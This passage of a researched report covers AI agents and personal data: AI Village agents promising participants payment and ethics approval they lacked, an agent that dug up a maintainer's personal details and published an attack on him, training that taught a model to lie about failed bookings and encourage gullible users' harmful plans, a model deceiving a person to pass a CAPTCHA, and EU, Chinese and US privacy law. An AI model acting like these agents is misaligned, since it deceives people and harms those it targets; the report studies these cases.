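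After the organisers told them to plan something they could carry out, the agents made an online survey and recruited 39 people, mainly by email and a Twitter post. The survey asked for the last digit of each person's birth year, which the agents meant to use to sort people into conditions. They never set up the sorting and noticed only when they exported the data on the last day, so they had no separate conditions to compare. This detail comes from AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, a timeline that Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised and that may contain errors.

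The agents made false promises without being asked to. GPT-5 drafted its own survey, which falsely promised payment and an ethics review board, but never showed it to the other agents or to any participant. The group's joint plan also promised money, confidentiality and ethics approval, none of which the agents had, so the organisers stepped in. According to the timeline, the recruitment materials still promised confidentiality on the ninth day, although anyone can watch the Village online. After an organiser pointed this out, the agents replaced the promise with a warning that answers would be public.

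The agents were probably imitating real studies. Models are trained on many consent forms, which usually mention payment, confidentiality and an ethics board. An agent that reproduces this wording without checking whether it is true can write a false consent form, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. People who signed up relying on that form would still not have given informed consent.

The organisers' records suggest that false claims without any visible intent to deceive are common. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, reports that the team searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about one in 1,700, in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. But Claude agents also tried to send about 300 emails promoting a game and a website about poverty benefits, and most of these contained invented claims,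 such as partnerships with charities. Only dozens arrived, because the rest went to addresses that did not exist. Monitoring an agent's reasoning for signs of deceit could therefore miss many of the false things it tells people.

Tekofsky calls the Village's results "existence proofs", meaning that they show what can happen but not how often. The Village has only one copy of each model, with its own accumulated memory, and the agents influence one another. The experiment shows that agents could recruit and question real people with fairly little help, but they were bad at it, partly because tests to keep out bots blocked them from several websites.

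Newer models are more reliable. Tekofsky notes that o3, an OpenAI model from early 2025, often imagined that it had a phone or a budget, and that GPT-5.2 had not done this. No one seems to have published a rerun of the human-subjects experiment with stronger models. AI Digest did repeat an earlier charity fundraiser with newer agents. Its *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) reports that they raised less, but cautions that the Village is not a laboratory experiment. A newer agent would probably remember to include the experimental conditions, but if its consent form were false, the study would be no more ethical.

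### An agent that investigated a critic

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun gathered information about Scott Shambaugh, apparently without being instructed to. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. The agent had proposed a change to matplotlib's code, and Shambaugh had rejected it because the project requires a human who understands each contribution and because he had set that task aside for beginners.

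In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that the agent responded by going through his past contributions to build a case that he was a hypocrite, searching the web for personal information about him, and publishing an attack on its blog. In the post, the agent accused him of prejudice, speculated that he felt threatened by AI, and presented invented details as fact. It later apologised. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent.

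The agent's operator then came forward anonymously. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. The operator says they then sent it only replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it.

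Shambaugh reprints the file of instructions that defined the agent's personality. The agent was supposed to have strong opinions, search for information before asking for help, and not back down if it was right. It was also not supposed to be nasty or leak private matters. Both the operator and the agent could edit the file, and the operator does not know when the line "Don't stand down" first appeared.

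If this account is true, the agent was assigned the goal of getting its code accepted and collected personal data to achieve it, though nobody had asked it to. The theory of instrumental goals predicts this behaviour. But a model trained on thousands of online quarrels, with a file instructing it to be combative, might write such a post even if it served no goal. Publicly insulting a maintainer is also a poor way to get him to accept code. In a second post, the agent listed "Research is weaponizable" among the things it had learned, but what a model writes afterwards is weak evidence of why it acted.

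How far the agent acted alone is also uncertain. Shambaugh puts the chance that it wrote the attack without the operator's direction or approval at 75%, the chance that the operator directed or approved it at 20%, and the chance that a human was pretending to be an AI at 5%. He found that the account had been active day and night for 59 hours, and that the attack appeared eight hours in. The long posts also followed one another too quickly for a person to have written them. These facts suggest that software was running the account, but they do not show whose idea the attack was. The operator could have messaged the agent at any time, and nobody has been able to verify the operator's story or the personality file. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogged about the case, thought that an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but pointed out that its owner could also very easily tell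 it to.

The operator described the project as "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. By that description, a person was experimenting on Shambaugh and other volunteers without their consent, regardless of what the agent was doing.

### Training that teaches models to tell users apart

The agents in these cases had written instructions that may explain some of what they did. Training can also teach a model to treat people in ways nobody described to it. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, trained partly on users' ratings, may be an example. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training could also teach a model to pick out susceptible users.

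Researchers had Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, talk to simulated users, most of them played by the original version of the same model. The simulated users rated its replies, and the researchers trained it to produce more of what got good ratings. They repeated this process several times.

In one set of conversations, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most users rated sensible advice highly, but some gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful plan. The model received a short background on each user, which implied that the first group were independent and the second were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were in the second group, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held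 when the backgrounds did not describe anyone as gullible.

The model learned, without being told, to look for susceptible people, because treating the two groups differently earned the highest ratings. The researchers had given it the backgrounds, so this part of the study shows a model learning to use personal data but not to collect them.

Another part comes closer to data collection. A user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see, and users gave bad ratings if the chatbot admitted this. The chatbot often learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. Sometimes it learned to ignore the error and carry on, for example by asking the user for more information. It had no use for the answers, and presumably asked because a question delayed admitting the error.

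The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. When another model removed the worst conversations from training, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but steered more users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change, and none for the model that targeted only 2% of users. A company relying on these tests could therefore conclude that nothing was wrong.

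The study simulated its users because repeatedly releasing such a model to the public would have been expensive and ethically dubious. Simulated users may reward crude encouragement more readily than people do. The researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, but the largest of these was small by current standards. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) presents experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India, on questions of health, finance and public policy. It measures separately how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people change their beliefs or behaviour. A similar experiment, with participants' consent, could test whether models also target susceptible people outside simulations.

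A model can target people only if it can tell them apart. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, examined what happens when it can't. They trained a small Qwen model on the reactions of simulated users and varied the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, from none to half. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong.

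Before this training, the model sided with 34% of the writers whom readers had judged to be at fault. This figure rose by three to four points for every ten percentage points of validation-seekers among the training users, and hardly changed when there were none. The model could still distinguish writers who were at fault from those who were not, but it became more likely to side with both. Asking for honesty did not measurably reduce the increase. Among writers at fault, the model's approval rose by 11 points for those who asked it to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 for those who did not ask.

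When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model mostly learned to target its flattery instead. It sided with at least 96% of people who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with others who were at fault. Hiding information about users from a model may thus protect susceptible people from being singled out, but everyone then gets some of the flattery. An assistant's memory could make targeting easier. If it recorded that the chemistry teacher likes reassurance, a model trained on her ratings could learn to treat her differently from a colleague who prefers bluntness. This is a guess, since Zhang and colleagues told the model the users' goals rather than having it infer them from months of chats.

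The study's main experiment used one small model and one kind of simulated user, but the study also tested six published models that other developers had trained to be empathetic. Five of the six sided more often than their original models with writers who were at fault and had asked for honesty. The empathetic models also differ from the originals in other ways, so the mix of users may not be the only cause.

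### Developers' rules and whether models follow them

Anthropic trains Claude using a constitution that describes how the model should behave. It includes privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh. Under the January 2026 version, companies that build products on Claude cannot make it help with illegal actions against their users, such as unauthorised data collection, but this protection does not cover collection that the law allows.

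OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells its models not to give out private information about people, even if it is available somewhere online. It also asks for caution when a model combines public facts from several sources, because details that are harmless separately can together help someone harass a person. Since 2025, it has also barred models from pursuing goals that nobody has given them, and it lists accumulating data as an example. This directly addresses the worry about instrumental goals, provided that training makes models obey it. Like Anthropic's constitution, the Model Spec governs the model's behavior but not what the company records.

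A written rule can fail, as the file behind MJ Rathbun shows, so researchers test how agents behave when a task gives them access to private information. Many of these tests use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that passing on information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. For example, the teacher's doctor may tell a sleep specialist about her insomnia, but should not tell her headmaster.

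PrivacyLens, a benchmark from 2024, gives a model a task such as writing an email, along with material that includes things the recipient should not learn. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. The models were better at judging whether a disclosure was acceptable than at avoiding it when they acted, so a model that can state its developer's privacy rules may still break them.

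Later benchmarks test agents as they carry out tasks. *MPCI-Bench* (2026), which extends such tests beyond text, describes AgentDAM as an assessment of agents that act on websites by themselves. AgentDAM checks whether an agent uses only the personal data its task requires. This is closer to testing for unasked collection than most leak tests are, because an agent fails if it handles more data than the task needs, regardless of who sees the data.

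Privacy is hard for an agent to protect in an office because much of what it reads there is confidential. *CI-Work* (2026) typically gave each agent four facts that a task required and four sensitive ones that it should have left out. Across nine models, the rate of privacy violations ranged from 16% for DeepSeek-R1 to 51% for Grok-3. Passing on more of the necessary information was associated with more leaks, so choosing a thorough agent may mean accepting more violations. The scenarios were invented, and GPT-5.2 both wrote and graded them. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3 date from early 2025, so these figures may not describe the strongest agents of late 2026.

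These benchmarks mostly measure what agents do with data they already have. The re-identification tests by Ko and colleagues are better evidence on whether agents go further than asked, since Claude 4.5 usually linked one person's records when the researchers had requested only an ordinary analysis. GPT-5 did so far less often with the same request, so the difference must come from the models or how they were set up. An agent may link records as a sensible step in the analysis, without aiming to identify anyone, and the user may then get a name they never asked for.

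### Who answers for a study run by an agent

If GPT-5 had sent out its draft survey, people would have taken part for a payment that nobody intended to make. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* (Hosseini, Murad and Resnik, 2026), an essay in the bioethics journal Hastings Center Report, lists deceiving research participants among the things agents might do to complete a task. It describes a test in which a model got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to be visually impaired.

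Hosseini and colleagues warn that such cases could create a "responsibility gap", in which no one is fully responsible for the harm. A machine cannot be held accountable, because it is not a moral agent. The researchers who used it may not be fully responsible either, if they had too little training or could not have checked the results. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that research teams appoint an "AI guarantor", who would answer for everything an agent contributes. They also want researchers to decide in advance which tasks not to automate, since safeguards built into an agent may fail in situations that its training did not cover.

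Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, compare an agent to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop. The child caused the damage, but the parent is to blame for failing to supervise. They argue that scientists should likewise oversee their agents, disclose what the agents did and answer for the results. They also consider it reckless to use AI in research without reviewing its output. This matters in the United States because federal rules on research misconduct cover reckless acts as well as deliberate ones.

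One objection is that universities do not usually hold a senior scientist fully responsible for a student's misconduct. Resnik and colleagues sympathise, but reply that an agent, unlike a student, cannot take the blame, so excusing the scientist would leave no one responsible. They admit that punishing a scientist for an agent's misconduct would be legally new and would require someone to define where negligence ends and recklessness begins. A related argument published on AIhub is that describing an agent's ability to work unsupervised as though it were moral independence makes it easier for the humans involved to avoid blame.

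In the Village experiment, the organisers did roughly what a guarantor would do. They read the agents' plans, noticed the false promises and had the agents remove them. An ethics board would have been less able to do this, because it approves a plan before a study starts and these agents kept changing theirs. A guarantor has to watch the study while it runs, which takes up some of the time the agents were supposed to save. This was manageable with six agents and 39 participants, but it would be much harder with hundreds of agents each writing to different people.

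The proposals also depend on knowing who the responsible human is. MJ Rathbun's operator remains anonymous, so no journal or employer can impose a penalty. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh wants online platforms to be required to enforce rules that make agents identifiable, trace each one to its owner and hold the owner liable. Such rules would help with agents that need an account on a platform, but they would help less with an agent that collects information quietly and publishes nothing, because the person it investigated might never know there was anyone to trace.

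## How far data protection law in Europe and China limits collection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, protects the chemistry teacher when she confides in an assistant and when someone else writes about her online. Most of its duties fall on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The controller of a chat assistant's data is normally the company that runs the assistant.

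Suppose the teacher tells ChatGPT that her insomnia has got worse since she quarrelled with her sister. Suppose also that ten years ago a former pupil wrote on a public forum that his chemistry teacher, who ran the village choir, had missed a term because of depression, and that a developer's software now copies the forum into a training set. Both her message and the pupil's post contain personal data about her, but she wrote only the message.

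### Finding a lawful ground

A company needs one of six lawful grounds for everything it does with personal data. To answer the teacher's message, OpenAI can rely on its contract with her, since it can't reply without processing what she typed. Training the next model on her message is harder to justify that way, because the assistant can answer her just as well without training on her chats. For the forum post, the developer may have no contract with her, and it can't realistically ask everyone mentioned on a scraped website for consent. Developers therefore often rely on "legitimate interests", a ground that does not require consent.

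Two principles apply whatever legal ground a company relies on. Under purpose limitation, the company must specify what it wants the data for and may not reuse them for an incompatible purpose. Under minimisation, it may use only the data it needs for the specified purpose. A model can learn how people describe insomnia without learning the name of a user's sister, so the developer should at least consider masking the name.

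The most detailed guidance on how this applies to AI is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issued after Ireland's regulator asked for a common position. The EDPB brings together Europe's national data protection regulators. The opinion is not a law, but regulators are supposed to take the utmost account of it. Under the opinion, a developer should describe its purpose in some detail even early on, including the type of model and what it should be able to do.

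### The three-step test

A company that relies on legitimate interests has to pass three steps, and fails if it fails any of them.

The developer must first have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Most developers can meet this requirement easily, since the EDPB gives building a conversational assistant as an example. A possible future use for the chats would not be enough.

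The company must then show that it needs the data. If it could achieve the same purpose without personal data, or with less, the processing is not necessary. A developer that trains on every user's chats by default would therefore have to explain why volunteers' chats would not be enough.

Finally, the company has to weigh its interest against those of the people concerned. Regulators consider how private the data are, how many people are affected, whether any of them are children, and what people could reasonably expect. The teacher has an account, so the company can tell her about the training and let her opt out. But according to the EDPB, mentioning the training in the privacy policy doesn't by itself mean that users expect it. The forum post is harder to defend in this respect, because its author did not write it for an AI company and the teacher may not know that it exists.

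A company that would otherwise fail the balancing test can add safeguards, but steps the GDPR already requires do not count. The EDPB's examples include leaving time between collecting the data and training on them, so that people can object, and letting anyone opt out without giving a reason. For scraping, a developer could leave out websites that deal with sensitive subjects or whose operators signal that they don't want them scraped.

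The test's flexibility is both an advantage and a weakness. The company first applies the test to its own product, and a regulator may not review the result until years later, if at all.

### Health data, objections and erasure

The GDPR prohibits the use of some kinds of data, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless a specific exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and information that the person has "manifestly" made public, but not legitimate interests. The teacher did not publish the post about her depression, so the second exception does not cover it.

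The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this prohibition strictly in a 2023 case about Meta. It held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when collecting them, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. Taken literally, this would make nearly any large scrape of the web unlawful, because it will contain a post like the pupil's. The EDPB repeats the ruling in its opinion but doesn't explain what it means for AI training.

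When a company relies on legitimate interests, the teacher can object based on her particular situation. The company must then stop using her data unless it shows compelling grounds that outweigh her interests. She can also ask it to erase her data in several circumstances, such as after a successful objection or if the company used the data unlawfully. These rights work fairly well for a stored chat but much less well for a trained model, where no record can simply be deleted. The developer can filter the model's answers, retrain the model without her data, or try to make it "unlearn" the data.

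### Research under the GDPR

The GDPR relaxes some duties when an activity counts as research, whereas the American Common Rule adds some. A company may reuse data for scientific research even if it collected them for another purpose, and may refuse to erase them if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. In return, it must adopt safeguards, such as pseudonymising the data where the research allows.

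The GDPR's preamble gives scientific research a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work, so a developer could try to describe training as research. The developer would still need a lawful ground, and using sensitive data would require an exception based on EU or national law. The GDPR itself does not require an ethics board, so it would not have given the Zurich committee the power to stop the experiment on Reddit.

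### When a trained model counts as anonymous

If a model contained no personal data, the GDPR would not apply to the model itself, and the teacher would have nothing in it to erase. Developers can argue that a model is only a long list of numbers, but the EDPB says that information about people may remain "absorbed" in those numbers and that somebody may be able to extract it.

Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the probability of extracting personal data about someone in the training set directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the probability of obtaining such data by asking it questions, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology.

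To count as anonymous, a model must protect every person in its training data, not just protect people on average. A model trained on texts about ten million people that gives away nothing about 99.99% of them still exposes a thousand people, so it isn't anonymous. A model that only a company's employees can use may meet this standard more easily than one that anybody can download and attack. Some models can never meet it, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice.

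The developer has to prove its claim with documents and tests. Passing a test against known attacks shows only that the model resists those attacks. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the measures worked, it may conclude that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance. Developers of large language models will probably find such a claim hard to prove, since some models in Wen and Li's tests identified people without searching the web.

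The opinion also covers models that a company trained unlawfully. Regulators can fine the company, restrict the processing, or order it to erase part of the training set. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole set or even the model, provided that this is proportionate. What happens to later use of the model depends on where the personal data are:

- If the data remain in the model and the same company runs it, regulators decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful too.
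- If another company runs the model, it should have checked where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had found a breach. A school that buys an assistant can't simply ignore a published ruling against its developer.
- If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the earlier breach does not carry over.

The last rule gives developers a good reason to remove personal data from their models. It may also let a company keep the benefit of unlawful collection, though a regulator can still punish the collection itself.

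### How enforcement has gone

Italy's regulator, the Garante, acted first. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy until it had agreed to make changes. On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, a decision it announced that December, and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. Among other things, the Garante had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on users' data "without having an adequate legal basis", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

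A court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), the only reason was that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. The regulator in the country where a company has its main European office leads cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such an office in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had a lawful ground for training, which is now a question for the Irish regulator, at least in principle.

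The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the annulled decision the only final one of its kind in Europe. This seems too strong, because the Garante also fined Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million in April 2025 after finding that Luka lacked a proper legal ground and effective age checks. Earlier that year it had restricted the processing of Italians' data by the two Chinese companies that run the chatbot DeepSeek, which had gained millions of downloads within days, according to Garante Privacy (2026).

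The most important ruling on the substance favoured a developer. Meta planned to start training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts on 27 May 2025, and a German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop it. The court refused on 23 May. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and found no equally effective but less intrusive way to pursue it. It also gave weight to the fact that the posts were already public, and that Meta had told users and let them object or make their posts private.

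For posts that contain sensitive details about other people, the court held that the prohibition on using such data applies only once the person concerned asks for the data to be removed, as with search engines. This is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the Court of Justice's ruling. It would also do little to protect the teacher, who can't ask Meta to remove a post she has never seen. But the court examined the case only summarily, in urgent proceedings, and its decision does not bind courts in other countries.

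Ireland's regulator opened an inquiry in April 2025 into how X used public posts to train its chatbot Grok, and another in February 2026 into sexualised images of real people that Grok had generated. The regulator supervises many of the largest American companies, and critics have long accused it of being slow. PPC Land cites a claim by the campaign group noyb that companies had paid only 0.6% of the regulator's fines against large firms by September 2025, with billions still under appeal. Across Europe, 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Many complaints are minor or end in a correction, so the low rate does not prove that enforcement has failed, but a developer deciding whether to scrape the web has had little reason to fear a quick penalty.

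### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Two of its bans, in force since 2 February 2025, directly limit data collection. One forbids selling or using an AI system that builds or expands a facial recognition database by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or from security cameras. The Dutch regulator had already fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million under the GDPR in 2024 for essentially this practice. The ban does not cover scraping photographs for other purposes, such as training an image generator.

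The other ban covers AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A school may not use cameras to find out which pupils are bored. But the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The ban therefore doesn't cover an assistant that concludes from the teacher's typed messages that she is depressed, even if she types them at work.

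The Act also includes rules close to the research ethics that some scholars want for AI products. A company that tests certain high-risk systems on people in real-world conditions before release generally needs their informed consent. It must explain the test's purpose, duration and conditions, and participants can leave at any time without giving a reason. A public authority must approve the plan, and the test can normally last up to six months, with one possible extension. Police tests are exempt from the consent requirement when asking for consent would prevent the test.

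High-risk systems include those that select job applicants, mark exams or assess creditworthiness. General chat assistants are not normally high-risk, and the rule covers tests before release rather than changes afterwards. The rule would therefore not require OpenAI to ask for consent before testing closing questions on half of its European users.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, the National Law Review reports. The rules on real-world testing are in a different chapter, so they appear to have applied since August 2026 as planned. The bans on face scraping and emotion recognition remain. The Omnibus loosens one limit on collection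 by widening the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A developer may need to know people's ethnicity to check whether its system treats them unequally.

### What the EU may change in the GDPR

A separate part of the Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR, but it is not yet law. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Earlier in October, Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps in Parliament as still far apart.

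Under the member states' text, a company could expressly rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI. In June, the member states still wanted to mention this only in the preamble, according to Noerr's *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*. A training set could contain sensitive data only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). For the post about the teacher's depression, this would replace a prohibition that developers widely ignore with a duty they could meet.

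noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the text a "digital expropriation" and argues that it would automatically put companies' interests first, including for data about people who never used an AI product. KIberblick disagrees on the law, pointing out that the balancing exercise is part of the legitimate-interests ground and would remain. KIberblick seems right about what the text requires. But noyb has reason to worry about its effect, because a company could cite the new article as evidence that lawmakers had already approved of AI training in general, and the safeguards in it largely repeat existing duties.

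The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states kept the existing definition after the EU's data protection regulators objected. Part of the idea survives in a new article on pseudonymised data, under which such data would not count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people behind them. The data would become personal again if the recipient passed them to somebody who can. A buyer of training data might find it harder to claim that it can't identify anyone, now that an AI agent can often identify people for a few dollars.

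### China's rules

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, resembles the GDPR but does not include legitimate interests as a general legal basis for using personal data. A company usually needs consent unless a narrower basis applies, such as a contract. It may use information that is already public within a reasonable scope, unless the person refuses or the use would significantly affect them. Sensitive information, which includes health, finances, location and anything about a child under 14, requires separate consent.

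China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. Services open to the public must not collect personal information they don't need or unlawfully keep inputs that can identify a user. If training data contain personal information, the developer needs consent or another legal basis. Under technical guidance from February 2024, a service that trains on users' conversations has to tell them and let them switch this off. If the option is in a settings menu, users must be able to reach it within four clicks of the main screen. The guidance appears to allow training by default, which is in some tension with a data protection law based mainly on consent.

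In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for human-like AI services, such as companions. The draft was stricter than the GDPR about conversations. Providers would need a user's separate consent to train on them, unless another law allowed it, and would have to let users delete their chat history. But providers would also have to assess users' emotions and how dependent they had become, and have a person take over when a user spoke of suicide. They could hardly do this without monitoring users closely, so these protections would also produce more sensitive data.

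Chinese law limits companies much more than it limits the state. The personal information law applies to public bodies, but they need not notify people when the law requires secrecy or when notice would impede their work. Other laws require companies to cooperate with national intelligence work and to hand over data that the police or security services lawfully need. The authorities can therefore still obtain conversations that a company may not use for training. In May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of Europeans' data to China, partly because TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of access under such laws.

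The GDPR does not fully restrain European states either. It does not cover national security, and a separate EU directive governs the police. The main difference from China is that Europeans can challenge surveillance in courts that have repeatedly struck down surveillance laws.

### Where the law has little effect

European law has the most effect on a company with an office in the EU, a known product and users who can complain. It has given those users settings and deletion tools, and has delayed or limited some features that Americans got first. It has much less effect on other kinds of collection.

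An inference about an identifiable person is personal data, and the Court of Justice held in 2022 that information can count as sensitive even if it reveals something sensitive only indirectly. So if an assistant concludes from the teacher's messages that she is depressed, that conclusion should have the same protection as a diagnosis. She can ask to see it and have it corrected, but only if she suspects it exists and the company can find it. The GDPR's special rule on automated decisions doesn't help much, because it covers only decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and choosing a gentler tone for her probably isn't one. A finding that people who write at night respond to sympathy isn't personal data until the company applies it to someone.

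People who never used the system have nearly the same rights as its users. The teacher's sister can object to the use of her data, and so can the teacher in the case of the forum post. In practice, they rarely learn that a company has the data. A company that scrapes information normally has to tell the people concerned, unless that would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB wants regulators to apply that exception strictly. It also suggests an opt-out list on which people could identify themselves before a scrape, though the teacher would have to give a company her details to stop it from collecting them.

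The GDPR leaves another gap for agents that work for private individuals, because it does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household" activities. If a neighbour has an agent compile a profile of the teacher and keeps it to himself, he may well be exempt. The company that provides the agent is not exempt for its own processing, but it may not know that the search concerns a neighbour. If he publishes the profile on the open web, he loses the exemption, because the Court of Justice decided in 2003 that publication to an unlimited audience isn't a household activity. The teacher could then complain about him if she could identify him.

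## How far United States law limits collection

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, and companies there do not need a lawful ground to collect personal data. If the chemistry teacher lived in California, a developer could train on her chats unless a particular law prohibited it or the developer had promised not to. The rules depend on who holds the data, what the data are about, the person's age and the state she lives in.

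### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, is the closest thing the United States has to a national privacy regulator. It can act against most businesses for "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

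A company that promises never to train on deleted chats and then trains on them has probably deceived its users. If its policy openly states that it trains on everything, the FTC would have to show that the practice is unfair, which is harder. This gives companies a reason to promise little, though they can't easily take back a promise they have already made. FTC staff warned in February 2024 that a company may break the law if it quietly rewrites its terms to let it train AI on customers' data.

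The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this general rule. Instead it seeks an order, and can ask a court for penalties if the company later breaks it. Such an order can cover models as well as data, and Jones (2026) gives two examples in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. Everalbum, which ran a photo app, had to destroy algorithms it had built with users' biometric data. WW International had to destroy any models built with data that its Kurbo programme had collected from children under 13.

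The FTC can also demand information. In its 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots, it asked the seven companies how they use and share what people reveal in conversation, and how they make money from keeping people engaged. It made these requests under its power to study an industry, without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The subpoenas it sent to Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 are more serious because they are part of an investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on privacy policies, safety incidents and safeguards. The subpoenas are not evidence that either company misused personal data.

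### Health, children and background reports

The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, hospitals, health insurers and the firms that handle data for them. If the teacher's doctor uses an AI system to write up her appointment, the system's maker normally has to sign a contract that restricts what it does with the notes. If she describes the same insomnia to ChatGPT at home, HIPAA does not apply. Washington State has tried to close this gap for its residents by requiring companies to get consent before they collect more health data than they need to provide the service someone asked for.

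The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a parent's verified consent before an online service collects personal data from a child under 13. It applies if the service is aimed at children or the company actually knows that a user is under 13. The FTC said in 2025 that a company also needs separate consent to give a child's data to another company for training AI. The Act does not cover children who are 13 or older, and an assistant's maker can avoid many of the Act's duties by not finding out its users' ages.

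Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies to companies that assemble information about people so that others can decide whether to hire them, lend to them or rent them a home. These companies must take reasonable steps to be accurate and let people dispute mistakes, and an employer needs an applicant's written permission to order a report. In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold, a company whose AI evaluates candidates for employers, arguing that its profiles are reports covered by the Act. Even if they win, the Act would probably not cover a headmaster who had his own agent search the web for the teacher, because he would not be buying a report.

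### California and the other states

About twenty states have general privacy laws. The best known is the California Consumer Privacy Act, which has been in force since 2020. It covers companies with more than about $26.6 million in annual revenue, and some smaller ones that trade in personal data.

Under the Act, OpenAI has to tell the teacher what data it collects, why, and how long it keeps it. It may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate. She can ask for a copy of her data, have it corrected or deleted, limit some uses of sensitive data, and forbid the company to sell it. The company needs consent before it sells data on anyone under 16, and a parent must give that consent if the child is under 13. But OpenAI does not have to ask an adult for permission before it trains on her chats.

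The Act also covers inferences that a company uses to build a profile of someone. In a 2022 opinion, California's attorney general concluded that a company must disclose these inferences on request, even if it drew them from public information. Since 2025, the Act has specified that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. The teacher could therefore argue, much as she could in Europe, that a developer should delete what its model has retained about her. But the Act excludes most information that is already public, so the former pupil's forum post about her depression may well have no protection.

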